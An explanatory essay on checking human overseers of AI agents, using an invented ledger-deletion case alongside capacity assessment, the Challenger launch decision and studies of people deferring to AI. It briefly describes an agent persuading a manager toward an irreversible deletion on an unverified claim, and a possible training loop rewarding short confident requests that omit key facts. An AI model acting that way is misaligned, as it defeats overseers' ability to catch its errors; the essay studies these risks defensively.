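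Klein's work seemed to conflict with that of Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting the errors of intuition. In 2009 the two published a paper in which they argued that an expert's quick judgment can be trusted only when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

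Studies of real crises show how much people rely on such judgment, but not always how well it works. *Decision-Making in Public Health Crises* (Al qaf'an, Alford and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, including one of a terrorist attack with mass casualties. Commanders there made most of the critical decisions in the first 30 minutes, using their experience to assess the situation, and adjusted those decisions later. The study described these decisions but said little about their quality. Commanders can also redirect an ambulance if they learn more, but nobody can adjust a deletion afterward.

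The manager in the ledger case has had plenty of practice at approving requests but very little feedback. A harmful approval may look exactly like a harmless one until a customer complains weeks later. After a refusal, the manager may never learn what the action would have done. The cues are also less dependable. Smoke behaves much as it did ten years ago, but agents combine actions in new ways, and a software update can change the mistakes they make. A request to rebuild the live ledger is probably rare, so the 60 approvals earlier in the shift are not practice for it.

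Some of the manager's other decisions may meet both conditions. If the manager has frozen payments dozens of times and seen the effect within a minute each time, they can probably judge quickly when to do it again. The same may be true of restarting a familiar server. Experience also seems to protect people somewhat against relying too much on AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the more experienced pathologists relied on it less.

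An experienced manager's bad feeling about a request deserves weight even when they can't explain it, because the company can respond with a reversible freeze, but a good feeling should not count as a reason to approve the deletion. The company could improve the manager's judgment by running drills on a practice ledger with known faults and giving the answer immediately, though the manager would learn to spot only the faults somebody thought to include.

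### Testing a deadline

To judge whether a deadline leaves enough time, the company first needs to know how long a proper check takes. It should measure this beforehand by timing competent people who do not know whether the practice request is faulty. It should allow for slow runs as well as average ones, since half of all attempts take longer than the median. These invented times continue the ledger case:

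| Step before approving the rebuild | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the request | 1 |
| Confirm the age and source of the backup | 4 |
| List the payments made since the backup | 10 |
| Restore the backup to a test copy and compare it with the live ledger | 90 |

The total is 105 minutes. An engineer could run the comparison while the manager does the rest, but the result would still take an hour and a half.

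The time available may be shorter than the prompt suggests. "Within 30 minutes" could mean that the rebuild must start by 03:10 or that it must finish by then. If it must finish, the company has to subtract the time that the rebuild itself takes:

time left to decide = time until the deadline − time the action takes

If the rebuild takes 20 minutes, this leaves 10. The manager would have time to read the request and confirm the age of the backup, but not to list the missing payments. The deadline also rules out the comparison on the test copy, which in the earlier example improved the catch rate far more than replacing a tired reader did. If someone approves anyway, the log should record which checks they skipped.

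The manager should next establish who or what set the deadline. It might come from outside the company, for example if a bank starts a settlement run at 03:10 and will use whatever the ledger contains. The manager can confirm that in the bank's schedule. It might be the company's own promise to restore service within half an hour, which a director can decide to break. The approval software may cancel unanswered requests after 30 minutes, in which case the agent can ask again. If the agent estimated the deadline itself, the manager should ask what the estimate is based on and look for confirmation outside the agent's message.

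Then the manager should ask what would happen at 03:11. Sometimes nothing would happen, or losses would grow slowly. If passing the deadline would cause permanent damage, the company needs a holding action that prevents that damage. A payment freeze may stop the settlement run from spreading errors. But if the deadline exists because the system deletes old backups at 03:10, freezing payments would not help, and somebody should copy the backup.

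A real deadline with no holding action is an emergency. On the case's figures, approving the rebuild unread costs $500,000 on average, so it is the better choice only if missing the deadline would cost more than that. Even then, the company should look for a reversible version of the action, such as building the new ledger beside the old one instead of over it. If it can foresee such emergencies, it should decide in advance how to handle them, while people have time to debate the options.

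At 02:40 the manager should start the freeze before investigating the deadline, because five minutes of unnecessary freezing costs only about $830. The manager can then ask the agent what sets the 30-minute limit and where to confirm it. If the settlement run sets the limit, the manager checks that the freeze covers the run. If the limit is a timeout in the approval software, someone can extend it. If nobody can find a source for the limit, the freeze stays in place and an engineer looks for anything else that might go wrong at 03:10. Meanwhile, the comparison on the test copy can begin. It should finish soon after 04:10, so the rested manager will have the result at 06:00.

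## Questioning the overseer about the proposed action

The manager who arrives at 06:00 has slept, has no urgent deadline and can read the result of the comparison on the test copy. That manager could still approve the deletion without understanding it. Records of sleep and past approvals would not show this, so somebody has to question the manager. Psychiatrists have a well-studied way of questioning patients about a proposed treatment. A company can adapt this method if it also allows for the difficulty psychiatrists have had in judging the answers.

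### How the MacCAT-T works

The most widely used interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which Sommerlatte and colleagues used with their cancer patients. Grisso, Appelbaum and Carmen Hill-Fotouhi introduced it in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). The interview usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. Its questions are about the patient's own illness and the treatment offered, so the clinician has to prepare new ones for each decision.

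The clinician starts by telling the patient about the disorder, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The patient then explains this information in their own words. Next, the clinician asks whether the patient believes the information applies to them, how they compare the options, and what they decide. Each answer earns 2 points if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate. The table draws on the description in *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Bertrand, van Duinkerken and colleagues, 2017).

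| Part | What the clinician listens for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | An accurate paraphrase of the disclosure | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Whether the patient accepts that they have the illness and that treatment might help | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Consequences of the options, including some the clinician did not mention, and a comparison between them | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | A clear decision | 0–2 |

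Bertrand and colleagues interviewed 71 people with Alzheimer's disease, who averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 3.3 out of 8 for reasoning. People can evidently state a decision clearly even when they can say little about its consequences.

In the 1997 trial, 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder did worse on average than 40 people without mental illness. But many of the patients did just as well, so the questions were still needed even when the diagnosis was known.

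### Why it has no pass mark

According to Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, the interview's developers did not intend its scores as criteria for incapacity, and nobody has validated a cut-off. Adding the four scores together does not make sense either, because a patient who does not believe they are ill could still score 16 out of 20.

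How much of each ability a person needs also depends on the law and on the decision. Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues (2007), in *Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research*, give this as the reason the MacCAT-CR, a sister tool for research, has no overall score. Psychiatrists in their study watched recorded interviews with 101 people, 90 of whom had a severe mental illness, and judged 25 of the 101 incapable of consenting to a drug trial. To measure what a pass mark would do, the researchers compared these judgments with the scores for understanding, which run from 0 to 26 on the MacCAT-CR.

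| Highest failing score | Incapable people who would fail | Capable people who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56% | 0% |
| 18 | 80% | 8% |
| 21 | 88% | 32% |

The right pass mark depends on how common incapacity is. Suppose 10 people in 100 are incapable and anyone who scores 21 or below fails. About 9 of the 10 incapable people would fail, but so would about 28 of the 90 capable people, so roughly three-quarters of those who failed would be capable. If half the group were incapable and anyone who scored 15 or below failed, nearly a third of those who passed would be incapable.

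The result also depends on how the passing thresholds are set. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers compared the same patients' answers against two sets of thresholds. They found that 84% of the patients fell short on at least one ability when the thresholds were based on normal scores, compared with 62% when they were based on expert judgment.

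A company still has to set a passing mark, and should do so for each type of action before a request arrives, when nobody knows which overseer will pass. A strict mark makes sense for the ledger because a longer freeze does far less harm than a mistaken deletion.

### How far assessors agree

Trained assessors score the MacCAT-T very consistently. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013), three psychiatrists scored 39 psychiatric inpatients. Their agreement on the interview's four parts ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 means identical scores. According to Western University's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, two research assistants and one of the interview's authors reached 0.87 to 0.99 in the original trial. This suggests that an assessor need not be a psychiatrist.

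But the Greek psychiatrists all scored the same interviews. One of them conducted each interview, and the other two listened to the recording. Their agreement shows that they applied the scoring rules similarly, but a different interviewer might have gotten different answers from the same patient.

Doctors agree much less when they give an overall verdict without scoring rules. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five physicians watched recordings of the same structured interviews and judged each person competent or incompetent. They agreed on 98% of judgments about healthy older people but only 56% of judgments about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for clinicians, describes the physicians' agreement as no better than chance. Agreement improved when Marson's group later asked physicians to apply specific legal standards to such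 patients.

Marson's physicians watched a structured interview and still disagreed, so structured questions were not enough. The physicians also needed a shared idea of what counted as a good answer. Experience and a briefing may also help, since the psychiatrists who judged the recordings for Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues had both and agreed fairly well on simple verdicts.

In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists, including a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and an anesthetist, each interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in their own way, without structured questions, and rated their decision-making abilities. The correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from −0.01, meaning no relationship, to 0.65. These figures somewhat exaggerate how unreliable the judgments were, because each specialist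 asked about a medical situation from their own field. A patient might be better able to decide about an anesthetic than about a different medical situation, so some of the differences in ratings could be correct.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

High agreement can arise by chance when almost everyone passes. If two assessors each passed 95% of managers at random, without listening to a word, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for this:

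kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The psychiatrists in the study by Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues had a kappa of 0.69, whereas two assessors who judged at random would have a kappa of 0.

Even perfect agreement between assessors (a kappa of 1) would not show that their verdicts are right, because they can share a mistake. Disagreement is more informative about accuracy. If two assessors give opposite verdicts on 40 of 100 people, one of them must be wrong in each of those 40 cases, so they average at least 20 errors each.

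Researchers can't directly measure the accuracy of capacity assessments because they have no independent way to know who has capacity. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 instruments and found that developers often checked them against expert opinion, or against a general test of mental functioning that is unsuitable for judging capacity.

The best-known philosophical challenge to the MacCAT-T concerns people who score well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes interviews with ten young women with anorexia who scored about the same as healthy people. Most intended to keep losing weight, and they said that thinness mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such patients have capacity, and the question would remain open even if several assessors all gave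 them full marks.

Even allowing for those limits, doctors overlook a worrying amount of the incapacity that formal assessments find. In 2004, Vanessa Raymont and colleagues reported that 31% of the 159 medical inpatients they interviewed lacked capacity, and that the clinical teams had rarely noticed. A 2011 review by Laura Sessums and colleagues found that doctors recognized only 42% of patients who lacked capacity, though they seldom judged a capable patient to lack it. Doctors likely miss incapacity partly because they seldom question patients who agree with them.

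Kupsch and colleagues note frequent calls to assess everyone who requests assisted suicide, whether or not there is any doubt. The company should likewise assess every overseer who proposes to approve an irreversible deletion.

### Why the agent's summary is not enough

In a MacCAT-T interview, the clinician gives the patient the facts and then scores the patient's answers against them. If the clinician has the diagnosis wrong, a patient who repeats it accurately still gets full marks for understanding. This is acceptable in hospitals because the interview tests the patient, and other safeguards exist for the diagnosis. But an overseer's job is to check the agent, so if the overseer's answers were scored against the agent's account, the overseer would be rewarded for repeating the agent's mistakes.

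Suppose the agent has misread the date of the backup. Its summary gives the wrong date, and the manager reads the summary carefully, explains it perfectly and approves the deletion. The manager has understood the summary but not the situation. A rough formula separates the two problems:

catch rate = share of mistakes visible in the overseer's information × share of visible mistakes the overseer notices

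Suppose that only 20% of bad rebuilds look wrong in the agent's summary, and that the manager notices half of those. The manager therefore catches 10% of bad rebuilds. If a good interview made the manager notice 90% of the ones that look wrong, the catch rate would rise to 18%, which is worth $40,000 per request on the case's figures. If independent records instead made 70% of bad rebuilds look wrong, and the manager still noticed only half of those, the catch rate would rise to 35%, worth $125,000. Doing both would raise it to 63%. These percentages are invented, but questioning the manager about the summary can't raise the catch rate above the share of bad rebuilds that look wrong in it, which is 20% here.

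Information is independent if the agent neither wrote it nor chose which parts to show. Examples include the backup system's own log and the bank's record of payments. A dashboard that the agent can edit is not independent, nor is a report from a second AI system that has read only the agent's summary. The assessor needs independent information too, because otherwise they can only score the overseer's answers against the agent's account.

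### Six questions for an AI action

Kupsch and colleagues found that no existing instrument would suit requests for assisted suicide without limitations or adjustments, because most assume a patient with an illness and a choice of treatments. An interview about an AI action needs more rewriting still. A short version could ask:

1. What exactly will the agent do?
2. Which parts of that can nobody undo?
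3. Who is affected if it goes wrong, and how?
4. What else could you do?
5. Why is this better than the alternatives?
6. What would change your answer?

The first two questions test understanding, the third tests appreciation, and the rest test reasoning. A correct and specific answer earns 2 points, a vague or incomplete one earns 1, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The assessor should also ask "How do you know?" about the important facts, and give at most 1 point if the agent is the overseer's only source. The overseer then states the decision in one sentence, which the company should record but need not score, because almost everyone in the study by Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues got full marks for stating a choice.

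The table imagines the answers of the on-call manager at 02:40, before anybody mentioned the freeze, and of the rested manager at 06:00.

| Question | On-call manager | Score | Rested manager | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It rebuilds the ledger from the backup." | 1 | "It deletes the live ledger and replaces it with the 23:00 backup. I checked the time in the backup log." | 2 |
| 2 | "Nothing, we've got a backup." | 0 | "The deletion. The engineer found 4,112 payments made since 23:00, and our only copy is in the live ledger until we export them." | 2 |
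| 3 | "Customers, I suppose." | 1 | "Customers." | 1 |
| 4 | "Approve it or deny it." | 0 | "Stay frozen and repair the ledger by hand, or wait for enough storage to build a new one beside it." | 2 |
| 5 | "The agent says the ledger is corrupted." | 0 | "The repair takes two days and the storage takes three. Two more days frozen would cost $480,000, and the backup matches the bank's records up to 23:00." | 2 |
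| 6 | "If the agent flagged a problem." | 0 | "If the export missed even one of those payments." | 2 |

The on-call manager's last answer is the most worrying because it leaves the agent to check itself. The manager had been awake too long to approve the deletion anyway, but a rested person could give the same answers.

For an irreversible deletion, the company should require 2 points on every question, since each ability is necessary under the standard it has adopted. The rested manager still has to improve on the answer "Customers." The assessor can ask a neutral follow-up, such as "Which ones, and what would they see?" The manager might reply that the people behind those 4,112 payments would see money leave their bank and never arrive. That reply would earn the second point, but merely agreeing with an answer the assessor supplied would not.

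When an overseer has misunderstood something, the assessor should explain it again and then ask about it in different words. Adding pictures may not help much. Vossberg and colleagues showed half of their 30 patients with early Alzheimer's disease a brain scan, a diagram and the medicine's packaging, and found no significant improvement, although groups of 15 are too small to rule one out. They cite an earlier study in which explaining the information again was associated with better understanding.

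Nobody has tested whether overseers who do well on these six questions catch more bad requests. A company could test this by using the interview in drills where some requests contain a known fault, then comparing how often overseers who pass and overseers who fail catch the faults.

### Good answers without good judgment

Overseers will soon learn what a 2-point answer sounds like. The agent's prompt may provide one if the company tells the agent to list the irreversible effects and the alternatives. The assessor can avoid a rehearsed answer by asking about a particular case: "A customer paid us $50 at midnight. What will her balance show after the rebuild?" To answer, the manager has to work out that the payment came after the backup and will be missing unless somebody exports it and re-enters it.

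Plans can reveal whether someone believes the facts they recite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die without an amputation, but then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. An assessor should listen for similar contradictions in an overseer's plans. A manager who says that the deletion is permanent, and then suggests restoring the old ledger if customers complain, has not grasped that restoring it will be impossible.

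Questioning can also lead people to invent reasons. Tony Hope and colleagues suggest that some patients with anorexia construct a preference during the conversation so they can give their doctor a rational argument for refusing treatment. A manager who has already decided to approve may do the same when asked "Why is this better?" The assessor should therefore ask about the alternatives before asking for a decision, and give more weight to facts the manager has looked up than to a fluent argument.

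The questions will also become less useful if the company asks them too often. Five-minute interviews about all 60 of the manager's requests would take five hours of the shift, and by the end the manager would probably be answering as automatically as they had been clicking. The company should interview the manager only about actions that nobody can reverse.

Questioning the manager before a ledger rebuild costs little. The interview keeps payments frozen for five more minutes, which costs about $830, and it pays for that delay if it raises the catch rate by 0.17 percentage points, or one extra mistake caught in every 600 bad rebuilds. The assessor's time adds a little to the cost. The larger risk is that a manager who expects to pass the interview feels less need to read the engineer's comparison, so the assessor should have the comparison open and ask about a figure in it.

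## Checking for pressure at work and persuasion by the AI

The manager who arrives at 06:00 could answer all six questions well and still approve the rebuild for a bad reason. They might be afraid of the head of payments, so the approval doesn't reflect what they really think. Or the agent might have talked them into it, so the approval is sincere but adds little to the agent's own recommendation. A company needs different checks for the two problems.

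### When consent is not voluntary

Approval given under threat can be invalid even when the person is thinking clearly. Someone who signs a contract at gunpoint may understand every word of it. Lawyers call this kind of pressure coercion or duress. Undue influence is less obvious. It occurs when one person uses a position of trust or power to get an answer that does not reflect the other's own wishes.

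Miss T's refusal of a blood transfusion raised questions about both pressure and her capacity to decide. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have justified finding that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal, even if Miss T had been capable of deciding. He accepted that relatives may argue strongly, provided that the patient still makes the decision. A court must ask whether the patient means what they say or is only saying it "for a quiet life" or to satisfy someone else. He added that tiredness and pain make people easier to pressure, and that a parent or spouse is particularly hard to resist.

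English law takes precautions in some of these relationships. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords considered wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' debts. It said that a solicitor advising such a wife should meet her without her husband present and make clear that she has a choice.

An employer always has some power over its staff, so a company cannot remove influence altogether. It may tell a manager what an outage would cost, because that is relevant to the decision. The approval becomes suspect when the manager would face a personal penalty for refusing, such as a bad review or a lost bonus. Approval is voluntary only if the overseer has a working way to deny the action and can use it without penalty or fear of one.

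Fear lowers the catch rate even if the manager notices every fault they would otherwise have noticed:

catch rate = share of mistakes the overseer notices × share of noticed mistakes they are willing to refuse

Suppose the comparison on the test copy lets the rested manager notice 60% of bad rebuilds, but the manager dares to refuse only half of them. The catch rate then falls to 30%, which costs the company $150,000 per request, based on the case's figures.

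### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, took testimony on how the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to recommend the launch.

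Thiokol at first advised against launching Challenger. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, its engineers told NASA that the forecast temperature was far lower than at any previous launch. The coldest O-rings on an earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past one of that flight's seals. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least that warm. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program and signed its flight approvals, said he could not recommend launching.

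George Hardy, of the NASA center that managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. According to others, Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. He told the Commission that the quotation was taken out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

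Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realized they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA, then signed and faxed it.

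Normally, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this was reversed that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had too little data on cold O-rings to prove this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them did not.

Reversing the burden of proof in this way would change the ledger decision enormously. If the comparison on the test copy catches 60% of mistakes that would otherwise get through, freezing payments until 06:00 pays for itself once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.6%:

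$33,000 ÷ (60% × $10 million) ≈ 0.6%

A small doubt is enough for a manager to object to the deletion if they can ask for proof that it is safe, but they need to be nearly certain if they have to prove that the backup is faulty.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer." But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Mason also gave a technical reason for the change, citing tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center, observes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated later accounts. Without settling anyone's motives, a company can still learn from the sequence of events, in which the discussion continued after Thiokol said no and ended when it said yes.

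The signed fax also hid the disagreement. William Lucas, the director of Hardy and Mulloy's center, saw it the next morning and considered the matter resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the argument.

### The managers' sleep

In an appendix on human factors, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident says its investigators reconstructed the five days before the accident with participants in the teleconference. They found that because NASA had called off a launch on 27 January, some key managers had "obtained only minimal sleep" the night before the teleconference, and others had risen so early that they had been awake and on duty for a long time.

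The appendix suggests this may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the call, but the Commission avoided specific conclusions about its effect on anyone's judgment. The sleep records cover managers from the NASA center, who were challenging the recommendation, not the Thiokol executives who changed it. A company that checks only its overseer's sleep would miss an exhausted director who is pushing for approval.

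The investigators also found very long working hours at the launch site. One manager of technical shops worked 26 days in a row, 17 of them for 12 hours or more, and later did a similar stretch in January. The Commission concluded that work at the launch site had not contributed to the Challenger accident, but it described an earlier near miss that closely resembles a bad approval. On 6 January 1986, during another shuttle's countdown, console operators misread error messages and pressed "Continue" when they should have overridden an automatic sequence, which drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the tank. The operators were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row, and the contractor's report listed fatigue as a major factor. The launch stopped 31 seconds before lift-off only because the engine temperature had dropped too low.

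### Having only one option

Software can also take away an overseer's choice without anyone applying pressure. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI grayed out the ones it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

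Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less about the situation and had less to do with the outcome. The researchers found no significant difference between having two, four and six options. People in every group rarely rejected every option, doing so in fewer than 2% of decisions overall. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting every option could not rescue the drone.

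Participants reported these feelings after a simulation in which nothing real depended on their choices. Those with one option also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available. Removing choices can make people safer when the software is reliably right. But the agent that would delete the ledger may be wrong, and without the freeze the manager would have little more choice than the participants with one option.

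### How often people follow an AI

An overseer who has real options and doesn't fear the boss may still let the agent decide. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026; full paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. The analysts estimated how much an advisory program had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

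During their work, the analysts faced four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent argued for it honestly, and the analysts did not know that its preference was random. They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had had no influence. The result matches what would happen if analysts adopted the agent's view in 72% of decisions and ignored it in the other 28%, agreeing by chance in half of those.

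Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, but when they justified them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. This influence would be hard to detect with the interview in the previous section, because an argument borrowed from the agent can sound like careful reasoning.

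Both answers were defensible and the analysts had no personal stake in either, so following the agent was not a mistake here. Changing one's mind after an honest argument is often sensible. The agent's direct effect of 17 percentage points on the final recommendation could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters less for the effect on the technical choices, because that effect was so large. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, though the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random.

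People also follow an AI when it recommends a plainly worse option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund were significantly less persuasive than the chatbot.

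Those participants were not professionals choosing with their own savings, but expertise gives only limited protection. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in which doctors tended to trust an AI's assessment even after seeing results that contradicted it. Experts may not notice such effects in themselves. The Transmitter cites an older experiment in which the number German legal professionals rolled on loaded dice influenced the sentence they then chose.

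Honest persuasion by an agent would not count as undue influence under Lord Donaldson's test, because the person still means what they say. But the company wants a second opinion, and if the manager would have agreed with whatever the agent proposed, their agreement is no evidence that the proposal is right.

### Whether using agents wears down skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time: "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. If an agent performs every restore, the payments company's engineers will gradually forget what a good backup looks like, and new staff may never learn.

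They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired overseers approve whatever is short and confident, training could teach the agent to write short, confident requests that leave out what the overseer needs to know, even if nobody intends this.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence that AI agents cause lasting damage is thin. The paper reviews existing research, much of which concerns older kinds of automation, essay writing with chatbots, or developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility and describe some of the findings they rely on as initial. They also cite research on conversations with Claude that left users with distorted beliefs or values. The Decoder reports that this research found a serious risk of distorted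 beliefs in only about one in 1,300 conversations.

Lost skill is also easy to confuse with ordinary reliance. An analyst who follows the agent may still be able to do the work alone. To detect lost skill, the company would have to test the same people without the agent repeatedly over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which could provide this test. If each on-call manager checked a backup by hand every month, the company would see whether they were getting slower or missing more faults.

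### A provisional judgment before the recommendation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. A request to delete the ledger already reveals the agent's view, so the software would first have to show the manager the problem, the independent records and the available options, without saying which one the agent proposed. The manager would choose one and write down a reason before seeing the request. Two minutes of this during the freeze would cost about $330.

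The analysts who switched sides show that having a first opinion does not stop people from following the agent, but writing it down lets the company see when they switch. If the manager changes their answer, the assessor should ask which new fact changed it, and someone should check that fact against a source other than the agent's message. The company can then run drills in which the agent's recommendation is wrong and measure how often its overseers abandon a correct first answer.

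### A record of refusals and what followed

Many companies log who approved an action. They should also log who refused, whether anyone asked again, who overruled the refusal and why, and what happened to the refuser at work over the following months. Companies need this record because people later disagree about retaliation. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reports that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the authorization, leaving Kilminster to sign it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents.

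After McDonald and Boisjoly testified about the launch decision, Thiokol changed their jobs. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. The Commission's chairman called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking." In the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*, a company official rejected that account, while two senators said they still had reservations. Whatever Thiokol intended, colleagues who saw this had a reason to keep quiet about later concerns.

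The record would also show repeated requests for the same approval. Suppose each approver independently catches 60% of bad rebuilds, and a refused request can go to another approver. With two approvers, both have to refuse a bad rebuild to stop it, so the catch rate falls to 36%. With three, it falls to about 22%. A refusal should therefore stand until somebody presents a new fact, and the original objection should stay attached to the request so the next approver sees it.

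Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and this applies to these records. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures, so if the company rewarded refusals, managers would start refusing good rebuilds. The company should use the records to find out whether managers can safely refuse, and keep them out of performance reviews.

### A private way to decline

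Near the end of the Challenger teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch. Nobody spoke, although engineers who had opposed launching half an hour earlier were still at Thiokol's end of the call. Asking people to object in front of their bosses and biggest customer is an unreliable way to learn what they think.

A company could instead give overseers a button that passes the request to someone else without asking for a reason. Pressing it would start the freeze, and the log would show the same neutral entry whether the manager was tired, ill, under pressure or unsure. The manager could attach an anonymous concern about the backup to the request. Only someone outside the manager's chain of command could see who had pressed the button.

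Use of the button can't be fully private on a small team, where everyone knows who was on call. Some managers might also use it to avoid unpleasant decisions, so the company should track how often the whole team uses it. If use jumps whenever a particular director is involved, the company should look more closely at the director than at the managers.

In the ledger case, the on-call manager at 02:40 cannot approve the deletion, so pressure matters most for the rested manager. Suppose the head of payments phones at 06:00, complains that the freeze has already cost $33,000, and asks for proof that the backup is faulty. The manager should reply that the agent's side has to show the deletion is safe. If saying so feels too risky, the manager can press the button.

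Suppose the manager stays, reads the records without the agent's recommendation, and writes, "Keep the freeze until we've exported the 4,112 payments." The agent then argues for deleting the ledger immediately, because the company can recover those payments from the bank's records later. This convinces the manager, who changes the answer to yes. When the assessor asks how the manager knows that the bank's records are enough, the manager's only evidence is the agent's claim. A ten-minute call to the bank, which adds about $1,700 to the cost of the freeze, reveals that its records show the amounts but not which customer accounts they belong to. The manager goes back to the first answer, and the ledger is kept until the export is complete.

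## What cooling-off rules in consumer law have achieved

A ten-minute call to the bank stopped the rested manager from deleting the ledger on the agent's advice, but only because an assessor asked the right question. A company could also require a wait before any approval of an irreversible action takes effect. Since the 1960s, consumer law has used cooling-off periods, during which a person either may cancel a commitment or must wait for it to take effect. Most consumer laws allow cancellation rather than require a wait, and few people cancel.

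### Why legislators impose delay

Governments usually justify cooling-off periods by pointing to high-pressure selling, decisions made in a passing emotional state, or missing information, according to *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by the Australian state regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria. Door-to-door selling could involve all three. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) recounts 1971 hearings held by the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at which witnesses pointed out that customers can't walk out of their own living room as they could a shop. Some people signed just to make the salesperson leave, and they had no chance to compare prices first.

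An overseer can face similar conditions. A director may pressure them with repeated calls, an outage may alarm them, and the prompt may leave out the age of the backup. But a delay helps only if something changes before it ends, as is also true of extra time before a deadline.

### Projection bias

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) explains how a passing emotion can lead to a lasting mistake. People know their feelings will change but underestimate by how much, so they choose for the future as though they would go on feeling much as they do now.

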